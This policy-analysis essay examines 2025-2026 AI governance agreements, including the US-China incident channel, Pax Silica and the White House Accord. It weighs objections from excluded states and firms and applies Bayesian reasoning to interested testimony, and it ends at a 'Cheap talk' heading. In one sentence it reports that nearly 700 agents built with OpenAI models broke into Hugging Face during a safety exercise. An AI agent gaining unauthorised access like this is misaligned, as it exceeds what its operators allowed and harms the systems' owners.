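# Objections from states and firms left out of great-power agreements on AI, and what they show about whether an agreement will fail

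## What have the great powers agreed on AI, and who was left out?

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI, comes mostly from a handful of companies in the United States and China. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments began to make agreements about it, some with each other and some with other partners. Nearly every other state, and most firms, will live with the results of talks they had no part in. Some of them say publicly that the agreements will not work. They may be right, but they also have something to gain by saying so. A government that wants a seat in the talks has a reason to doubt any deal made without it, and a company that would lose money under a rule has a reason to call the rule futile. How far their statements count as evidence that an agreement will fail depends first on what the powers have agreed, which so far is not much.

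### Terms

A *party* is a state or firm that has accepted an agreement. The United States and China are the parties to the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026. An *excluded actor* is a state or firm that is affected by an agreement but had no part in negotiating it, as Japan was with that channel. A *refuser* is a state or firm that was invited to join an agreement and declined, as the United States and Britain did in February 2025 when they would not sign the closing statement of the international AI summit in Paris. The labels apply to one agreement at a time, so China is a party to the incident channel but an excluded actor with respect to the American supply-chain pact of November 2026.

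An *objection* is a public statement against an agreement. It may contain a prediction, a threat, a bid for entry, a complaint of unfairness, or several of these. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that, when asked about the November pact, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, which is a complaint but not a prediction.

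"It will not work" can mean that a party will leave the agreement or stop complying, which is *breakdown among the parties*. The United States, for example, withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations. It can also mean that the parties will comply but somebody else will do what the agreement was meant to prevent, which is *defeat from outside*. For example, a group of allies might all keep a promise to withhold advanced chips from Chinese firms, while those firms rent the same computing power from a data centre in a country that promised nothing. This movement of a restricted activity to places outside an agreement is called *leakage*. Finally, it can mean that everyone will keep the agreement but it will not achieve its stated purpose, which is *inadequacy*. For example, Washington and Beijing might notify each other of an AI accident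 as agreed, but too late to prevent a crisis.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. The United States and China had last held one in May 2024, under the Biden administration (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the talks planned for September as the first official ones of Trump's second term solely on AI.

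After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published the result in a fact sheet late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists two outcomes. The governments will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI in general, with the next meeting by November. They will also set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents. Berkowitz adds that nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

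Those gaps could keep the channel from carrying useful information. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant who spoke to VOA, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought the likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, an incident that would plainly meet Triolo's threshold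 but might not meet Chan's.

By mid-November the channel was not yet operational, and senior officials still communicated mostly through direct contact, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, had said the week before that the two sides would use their November meetings to work out how to warn each other and how to share methods of testing advanced systems. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

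A fact sheet is a government's own account of a meeting. It can record a political commitment, but either side could stop using the channel without withdrawing from a legal agreement.

### The understanding on military decisions

A second US-China item is less clear. Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and the next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying both that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would cover a drone choosing its target, while the second would let the machine choose the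 target as long as a person had ordered the operation. "Involved" could also mean approving each strike or merely watching a screen.

VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. In Shenzhen the leaders did issue a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports alongside Bessent's remarks. It is not public whether Beijing objected to a sentence on AI or nobody proposed one. The public has mainly the word of one official from one party, who counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements and so, like the outsiders, has an interest in how it is judged.

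Trump's own remarks help only a little. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him saying that both leaders want regulations on AI, but VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the principle but worried that it was vague. Unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, he warned, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. In the terms above, he is warning that the agreement is inadequate, and his warning would apply even if both presidents were sincere.

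The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, so Bessent's spoken understanding falls outside the definition. The Convention does not rule out that a spoken agreement can have legal force, but someone would first have to establish what the two men said.

### The pacts with partners

On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed a rather different document with nine partners. The other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration and the State Department's announcement. The signatories declare a common understanding of two things worth protecting: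 the sensitive technologies behind AI (goods, software, materials, knowledge and components) and the critical infrastructure the supply chain depends on, such as ports, energy and communications. They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five.

The declaration does not restrict how its signatories build AI. It aims to keep the technology out of hostile hands. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* quotes the declaration's test, which is whether theft or illicit transfer "would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". The declaration should therefore not be judged as an attempt at AI safety.

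The San Francisco Declaration grew out of Pax Silica, a State Department supply chain initiative that began in December 2025. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, lists seven founding signatories, though VOA's account of the founding leaves out Britain. The EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, and *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, gave the number as 26 in November. Fewer than half of these signatories initially joined the San Francisco Declaration, although Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

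Pax Silica is a non-binding political declaration, as The Standard notes, and its wording fits. Treaty drafters use "shall" to create an obligation. In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories instead "affirm" and "recognize", and in the related *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* they express a "desire to pursue" a certain approach to AI.

The enforceable rule that week came from one government acting alone. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. This is US export law, not an international agreement, and the countries that host those data centres had no vote on it.

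In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Standard reports that it had 29 founding members and 37 members by November, mostly from the global South and including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Asia Times (2026) counted 28 nations that formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference in July, which is probably the same founding group without China. WAICO's programme focuses more on access to AI than on restraint. Its slogan is "AI for All", and its stated concern is that Western technology companies should not monopolise AI.

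### The White House Accord

Firms are parties to only one of the prominent agreements of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

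The accord is between the US government and companies under its jurisdiction, though people sometimes discuss it alongside the US-China talks. If a company breaks its commitments, the remedy has to come from American politics or a later American law. China and the EU have no standing to complain and no obligations under it.

### No treaty limits frontier AI

No binding multilateral treaty limits frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Once in force, it binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable a system may become or how much computing power a developer may use.

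Most claims about whether "the AI agreement" will last are therefore about arrangements that contain few commitments anyone could break, or about treaties that have only been proposed. This makes the claims hard to test. If the incident channel goes unused for a year, an outsider can't tell whether there were no incidents or one side stopped reporting them. Some objections also fail because they judge an agreement by a purpose it never had. A critic who says that the incident channel will not slow the race to build stronger AI is correct, but this doesn't show that the channel is inadequate, because neither government presented it as a way to slow the race.

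### Who is absent

The incident channel has two parties. The United Nations convened all 193 of its member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists the General Assembly resolution on which the dialogue is based among the UN's recent steps on AI. The dialogue, however, is a forum for discussion and cannot impose limits on anyone.

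The usual figure for how many states were left out comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. It compares participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit in 2023. Seven states took part in all seven. Another 118, about three in five of the UN's members and most of them in the global South, took part in none. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only G7 members could have taken part in all seven. The count also predates both Pax Silica and WAICO, and it includes governments as participants even if they only signed a text that others had written.

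In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) find that the EU's AI Act, the OECD principles and those of the Global Partnership on AI are gaining influence without the participation of most "Global Majority" countries. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation. They link this absence to a lack of resources. China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent; the United States has almost half of the world's data centres; and 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, against 67 per cent worldwide. Patents are a crude measure of who can build a frontier model, but the figures support the complaint of exclusion. They also help to explain why the United States and China might think they can settle AI governance between themselves.

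The states left out include *middle powers*, meaning here any state other than the United States and China that has economic or technical weight but does not lead in frontier AI. The Standard gives several examples: Japan supplies vital chipmaking equipment, South Korea dominates advanced memory, Australia has critical minerals, and Singapore is the hub of Southeast Asia's computing network. All four signed the San Francisco Declaration, but none is a party to the US-China channel. Some middle powers also have ties to both sides. Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance within days of signing the declaration, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

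The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit unnerved smaller countries that fear a division of the world into spheres of influence. Its example is Ukraine, so it offers little evidence about AI.

Firms were also left out. If Triolo is right about what the incident channel requires, AI companies will have to report under an arrangement they are not parties to. The White House Accord covers six companies and leaves out every developer outside the United States, including DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

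Under international law, states left out of a treaty cannot veto it and need not comply with it. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention says that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. For an obligation, the parties must intend to create one, and the outside state must accept it expressly and in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law and bind states that never signed, but only if states widely follow it because they regard it as law, and no such practice exists for limits on frontier AI. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. If Washington and Beijing signed a treaty capping the computing power a developer may use to train a model, the cap would bind them even if France objected. French companies could lawfully continue training above the cap unless France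 itself stopped them. Washington might respond with export controls or tariffs, but it could not accuse France of breaking the treaty.

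## What do the excluded states and firms say will go wrong?

Few excluded states or firms say outright that an agreement will fail. Between 2023 and 2026, governments outside AI agreements mostly complained of unfairness, asked for a place or threatened to respond. Most forecasts of failure came from newspapers and think tanks.

Of the objections that excluded states and firms make, only a *prediction* is directly about whether the agreement will work, and events can prove it wrong. A *threat* tells others what the speaker will do unless they change course, so the speaker has some power to make it come true. A *bid for entry* asks for a seat at the talks. A *complaint of unfairness* can be justified even if the agreement works. One sentence can be several of these at once. "Rules made without us will not hold" is a prediction if the speaker expects others to ignore the rules and a threat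 if the speaker plans to ignore them. In either case, it is also an implicit bid for entry.

### China outside American-led groups

China has the longest record of objecting. In November 2023, 45 countries joined an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China did not. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. If they were right, China chose to stay out so that it would remain free of the commitments.

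China was also absent from the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, which ten countries and the EU launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), written by Chinese academics, not officials, for a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily, gives two different explanations. It first says that Beijing chose to stay out, to "distance itself from the Global West-centric efforts" to set norms, but it concludes that China "must not be excluded", which implies that others kept it out. The article complains about the exclusion and argues for China's entry, but it doesn't predict that the network would fail. China had more to gain by joining, which would have given it a say in the testing standards that its developers may have to meet abroad, than from the network's failure, which would perhaps have brought more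 attention to its own conferences. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did take part at Seoul, as one of 16 firms that signed a separate safety pledge.

We learn little about the San Francisco Declaration, an AI supply-chain pact between the United States and nine partners, from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's objection to it, because the ministry had responded to press criticism in nearly the same words four months earlier. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026) records a question about press criticism of China's AI diplomacy, including a claim in The Economist that Chinese open-source AI was a trap. Lin answered that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference and conducting technological blockade". When a reporter asked his colleague Mao Ning about the newly signed declaration, she said there should be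 "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

The Chinese commerce ministry was more specific the next day, 17 November, about the new American rule on advanced chips. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying, "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures". This is an explicit conditional threat, but it names no countermeasure or date. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that it came just before Xi was to host Trump in Shenzhen, and that the ministry also urged Washington to return to consultation. The threat was therefore partly a negotiating tactic in talks China was already part of.

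Although the chip rule is not an agreement, the ministry's statement bears on the US-China talks because the spokesperson accused Washington of departing from the consensus that the two presidents had reached. Only a party to that consensus can make this accusation. If Beijing meant it seriously, it would be a warning of breakdown between the parties, from a government that knows what the two sides promised each other. The Foreign Ministry made the same accusation that day and also spoke of interference in China's trade with other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule requires American licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration two days earlier.

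The actual predictions about the pact come from *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which the staff of Science and Technology Daily, an official Chinese newspaper, published on 24 November. It argues that forcing China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. It adds that politicians can't easily take apart an industry that market forces have built, and that the United States cannot keep its technological lead by excluding others.

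The newspaper's evidence comes mostly from foreign sources, so readers can check it without trusting the newspaper. It cites an Associated Press report that American export controls had helped China's chipmakers grow while weakening Nvidia's position in China. It also cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that many middle powers are joining everything instead of choosing sides. Its third source, Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, is weaker because it wrote in January that Pax Silica had no implementation mechanism, ten months before the San Francisco signatories resolved to set up working groups.

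A larger problem is that the newspaper judges the pact by a purpose its signatories deny. Tseng notes that the declaration does not name China, and VOA reports that the State Department said from the start that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country. That claim is open to doubt, but if the aim is to stop theft and smuggling, the signatories could succeed while the world's supply chains stay as interconnected as they are now. The newspaper's main prediction would then be correct even though the pact had not failed.

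China has a large stake in the pact. If it failed, Chinese firms would obtain chips and equipment more easily, and Chinese models would probably meet fewer barriers abroad. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026* (2026), Mao recommended two of those models, DeepSeek and Qwen, as affordable AI for developing countries. It is hard to imagine China joining the pact, since its members want to keep sensitive technology from "hostile actors", but a seat would let Beijing dispute who counts as one.

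### China with a seat

Chinese officials talk differently about arrangements that include China. Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reports that when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he called for cooperation to keep AI "under human control" and to guard against safety risks. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a comment piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, reports that in September he had said both countries had the capability and the responsibility to do this. A two-member arrangement is about as exclusive as a grouping can be, but Xi justified it by what the two members can do. Washington might justify a pact among the countries that make the chips and the machines in the same way.

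An exchange on a different subject shows more clearly how a state's position can change when it is inside an agreement. On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to exclusive groupings in AI. Nine days later, a reporter asked the ministry about the secretariat of a UN agreement on marine life in international waters, because the US State Department had welcomed a joint bid by Chile and Belgium to host it. China belongs to that agreement and the United States does not. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United States "has no say" in the choice (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 25, 2026*, 2026).

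The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the United States could join the ocean agreement, whereas nobody had invited China to San Francisco. Still, the ministry dismisses an outsider's opinion when China is included and expects others to heed China's opinion when it is left out. China's interest in each case can explain both positions, but a general principle about inclusion can't.

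### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, a group of middle powers and smaller states published a joint statement on AI. Press coverage often contrasts it with the US-China talks. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated the statement. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

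They ask companies to adopt safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

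The Call doesn't mention the US-China talks or object to them. Its signatories "welcome the recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technology without specifying which. The Call also came too early for its signatories to judge how the talks turned out. American and Chinese officials had discussed an incident channel only the day before, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), and the White House announced the channel four days later.

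The signatories of the Call politely propose an alternative arrangement that would include them. They want the incident reports that Washington and Beijing plan to exchange to be shared among many governments, and they want a UN institution that would give them a permanent right to take part. They also want fairness, with stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI.

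One signatory came closer to a prediction. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", and that more countries must be involved. This implies that purely national safeguards will be inadequate. Wong didn't say how many countries are enough, so it is unclear whether a deal between two countries would also be inadequate.

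The Call is also the clearest official European response to the events of that September. Twelve European heads of state or government signed it, counting both Finnish leaders, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. Britain and France were not among the first to sign. No European government appears to have said publicly that the US-China channel will fail.

European governments have little reason to want the channel between Washington and Beijing to fail, because an AI accident that the two mishandled would hurt Europe as well. But a disappointing channel would strengthen the case for a UN institution, so the signatories have a mild interest in seeing it judged insufficient. They have a much stronger interest in being included, as an event in June shows. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a letter of 12 June in which the American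 commerce secretary directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access later returned, but users abroad had seen that one official in Washington could cut it off.

Governments may worry more about access to AI than about safety. According to Brookings, the UN received over 1,500 written submissions before its AI dialogue in July, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

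### Commentators in India, Australia and the Gulf

Commentators have been blunter than governments. The Tribune's article, published after the September summit, predicts that the US-China channel will be inadequate. It argues that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. American observers noticed the same lack of a definition, so one need not share India's interests to believe the prediction.

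The article then raises a very different fear, that the dialogue "could eventually become an effort to set rules for everyone else". In the first scenario Washington and Beijing can't agree even on when to pick up the phone, whereas in this one they cooperate so well that India has to live with the results. Both are reasons for an Indian to dislike the channel, but the second is a fear that it will succeed. Outsiders' objections often mix the two fears, which makes it easy to mistake the whole objection for a forecast of failure.

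The writer also wants India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settle the definitions alone. The article ends with a complaint of unfairness on behalf of the other 191 members of the UN. The writer openly acknowledges India's interest, arguing that competition between Washington and Beijing for markets may limit their collusion and give India leverage. India would therefore gain if the channel between the two powers stayed limited, because both would keep courting India.

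The Indian government itself has been quieter. It signed the San Francisco Declaration but not the Call, and The Tribune's writer thinks it prefers to keep its options open. Its standing argument is that AI governance must not make permanent the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. That objection would apply to a UN treaty as much as to a bilateral one.

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, wrote *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* for the Australian Institute of International Affairs about Trump's visit in May. He objects that the United States and China are deciding who may buy advanced chips, and on what terms, while Australia only watches. He proposes a coalition with Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore, which could buy computing power jointly or take a common position on chip exports. The coalition would have some leverage in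 seeking a say, because these countries make equipment and components that both powers need.

Amir doesn't predict failure either. He assumes that the bilateral settlement will last, though his own facts give some reason to doubt this. Washington had approved about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but guidance from Beijing then led the firms to pull back, and no chips had shipped. It looks as though each government was taking decisions that the other could frustrate, rather than the two dividing the world between them. If the settlement collapsed, Australia would gain time to build a coalition but would still depend on foreign computing power. The Australian government signed both the Call and the San Francisco Declaration.

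The most specific prediction that an agreement will break down among its parties comes from Siddharth Yadav and Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East, part of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. They cite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". They point out that a lead can shrink or reverse, and that the talks will change if it does. They leave open whether such talks can produce lasting safeguards. Unlike most of the objections, theirs includes a mechanism for failure, which could be observed if Chinese models caught up.

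Yadav and Heyes also report a grievance among India, the Gulf states and several Southeast Asian economies, which had aligned their AI plans with Washington on the assumption that it would keep advanced chips from China. When Washington licensed the H200 sales, these states could reasonably ask what they had gained from their loyalty. Yadav and Heyes favour a "third pole" in AI built around India and the Gulf, and there would be more time to build it if a US-China agreement failed or came slowly. That preference doesn't make their point about the American lead wrong, since the point rests on a public statement by the official who runs the talks.

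### Companies outside the White House Accord

No company outside the White House Accord on Super Intelligence appears to have objected to it publicly, though small laboratories, foreign developers and companies that release open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) would be plausible critics. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among those who attended the meeting on 29 September but did not sign.

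The silence of companies that didn't sign the accord is weak evidence that they endorse it, because it places no obligations on them and so gives them little to complain about yet. If they do object, it will probably be when someone proposes turning the accord's measures into law, a possibility the document leaves open. Under such a law, the external auditor and the board committee would cost a small laboratory far more, relative to its size, than they cost Google. Open-weight developers would have a further worry, since they cannot monitor a model once other people are running it.

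The nearest thing to an objection came from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the American debate over AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence", and that Mistral would not slow down. The article appeared the day after the signing, but he was criticizing the debate, not the accord. Several American AI executives had just called for slower development. If they had agreed to slow down and Mistral had carried on, that would have been a small case of defeat from outside, so his remark is partly a statement of what an excluded firm would do.

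Mensch has a commercial interest, because a slowdown confined to American laboratories would help Mistral catch up, as would European customers' nervousness about American suppliers. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises a newspaper column in which he warned Europe against depending on foreign models and said of the June suspension, "Nobody asked our opinion". The complaint is fair, but it also helps Mistral market itself as a European alternative.

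Six weeks after the CNBC interview, Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing safety commitments that promised shutdown mechanisms, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Being included in an initiative led by its own country's president may have made Mistral more agreeable. But a promise to be able to shut a system down also demands much less of a company than a promise to build more slowly, and Mensch never said he opposed shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft had stayed out of the White House Accord, but its signature here shows that it was not hostile to safety pledges in general.

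### The claims compared

| Objector | Agreement | Claim | Kind of claim | Interest | Can the claim be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li, Chinese academics | Network of AI safety institutes | China must not be excluded | Bid for entry, complaint | Failure: more room for China's own forums. Entry: influence on testing standards | No, it is a claim about what ought to happen |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | San Francisco Declaration | Nobody should form exclusive groupings in AI | Complaint | Failure: easier access to chips and markets. Entry: a say in who counts as hostile | No |
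| Chinese commerce ministry | None (US chip rule) | China will take countermeasures if the US persists | Threat | Failure: Chinese firms can rent chips abroad. Entry: a say in chip controls | Only loosely, as it gives no date or measure |
| Science and Technology Daily | San Francisco Declaration | Exclusion will raise costs and will not split the industry | Prediction, complaint | As for the Chinese government | Yes, over several years, from prices and trade data |
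| Signatories of the Call for Control | None named | The UN should explore a new institution | Bid for entry, with a point about fairness | Failure of the US-China channel: a stronger case for the UN. Entry: access and a say in standards | No prediction to check |
| The Tribune, Indian newspaper | US-China incident channel | Without a definition of an incident, nobody will know when to use it | Prediction, bid for entry, complaint | Failure: both powers keep courting India. Entry: a say in the definitions | Yes, if the governments publish a definition or an incident tests the channel |
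| Muhammad Amir, Australian researcher | US-China chip arrangements | Two powers are setting the rules for everyone | Complaint, bid for entry | Failure: time to build a coalition. Entry: more secure computing power | Partly, from licences and shipments |
| ORF Middle East | US-China AI dialogue | The talks depend on an American lead that may not last | Prediction, complaint | Failure: time to build a "third pole". Entry: preferential access to chips | Yes, if the lead narrows |
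| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | None (US safety debate) | Rivals use the debate to cover negligence; Mistral will not slow down | Complaint, statement of intent close to a threat | Failure of a slowdown: no limits on Mistral. Entry: influence on audit rules | The second part, from Mistral's conduct |

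## When is an objection from an interested party evidence?

An objection from a government with an interest in the outcome can still be evidence that an agreement will fail. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the government would be to object if the agreement were going to fail than if it were going to hold. If the government would object either way, its objection is almost worthless as evidence.

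### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds. A 40 per cent chance of failure means odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. With F for "the agreement will fail", H for "it will hold" and O for the objection, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(F \mid O)}{P(H \mid O)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(O \mid F)}{P(O \mid H)}$$

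The first fraction on the right comes from the *prior*, the probability a listener gives to failure before hearing the objection. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the objection if the agreement will fail divided by its probability if the agreement will hold. If the ratio is 1, the objection doesn't change the odds.

The numbers in this section are illustrative. Suppose the prior probability that an agreement will fail is 40 per cent, and that a rival of the parties would object with probability 0.95 if it will fail and 0.85 if it will hold. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the rival's objection raises the odds of failure from 0.67 to 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which rises from 40 to about 43 per cent.

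Suppose instead that the outsider is friendly, wants the agreement to work and dislikes criticising its allies in public. It would object with probability 0.5 if the agreement will fail and 0.1 if it will hold. The ratio is 5, so an objection raises the estimated chance of failure from 40 to about 77 per cent. The friend would miss half of all failures, whereas the rival would miss only one in twenty. But the friend's objection is much stronger evidence because the friend rarely raises a false alarm.

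Silence is also evidence. The rival stays silent with probability 0.05 if the agreement will fail and 0.15 if it will hold, a ratio of one third, so its silence lowers the estimated probability of failure from 40 to about 18 per cent. The friend's silence lowers it only to 27 per cent, because the friend is usually silent anyway.

If a rival's objection raises your estimate that an agreement will fail, its silence has to lower that estimate, and the two changes have to balance on average. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains why with car advertisements. If you expect watching an advertisement to make you like the car more, you are biased, because you should expect new information to leave your estimate unchanged on average. You may think better of a car because the company chose to show you an advertisement, but only if you would have thought worse of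 it if the company hadn't. In the example above, the rival objects 89 per cent of the time and is silent 11 per cent of the time, and the weighted average of the two resulting estimates is the original 40 per cent. A listener who raises the estimate whenever a rival complains, but never lowers it when the rival is quiet, will come to expect failure whatever happens.

The 18 per cent figure is fragile, however, because it depends on two small probabilities that nobody can know well. If the rival would object to a sound agreement with probability 0.93 instead of 0.85, its silence lowers the estimate only to 32 per cent. A rival may also be silent because it is negotiating a side deal, or because the agreement imposes no obligations on it, as with the companies outside the White House Accord.

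### Ten objectors with one motive

Suppose ten rivals object, each with the same probabilities as before. Multiplying the odds of failure by 1.12 for each objection is valid only if the objections are independent of one another, given whether the agreement will fail. Multiplying ten times would raise the probability of failure to about 67 per cent, so ten weak objections would be enough to change the forecast from probable success to probable failure.

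The multiplication is valid only if the objections are independent given whether the agreement will hold or fail. That is, among agreements that will hold, knowing that one rival objected must not raise the probability that another did. Rivals with a shared motive will usually break this condition. If all ten want access to the same chips, a concession on chip licences would silence them all, and without it all ten will complain. If they work from one brief, perhaps a statement circulated by the largest, the other nine objections were certain once the first existed, so the right estimate is still 43 per cent.

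*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) defines signals so that two that always agree count as one, because someone who has seen the first learns nothing from the second. Equally reliable signals count separately if they are independent.

Real cases fall in between. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the ten rivals are following the same brief and a 10 per cent chance that each decided independently. Ten objections then raise the estimate to about 44 per cent, one point higher than the first objection alone. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the estimate is 50 per cent. So a listener who doesn't know whether the rivals coordinated learns much more by finding out than by counting objections.

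The same mistake causes a larger error when the objectors are friendly. Two independent objections from friends, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, raise the estimate from 40 to 94 per cent. If the second friend was only repeating the first, the estimate should be 77 per cent. Allies read one another's assessments and share intelligence, so they are quite likely to repeat each other in good faith.

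### Cheap talk

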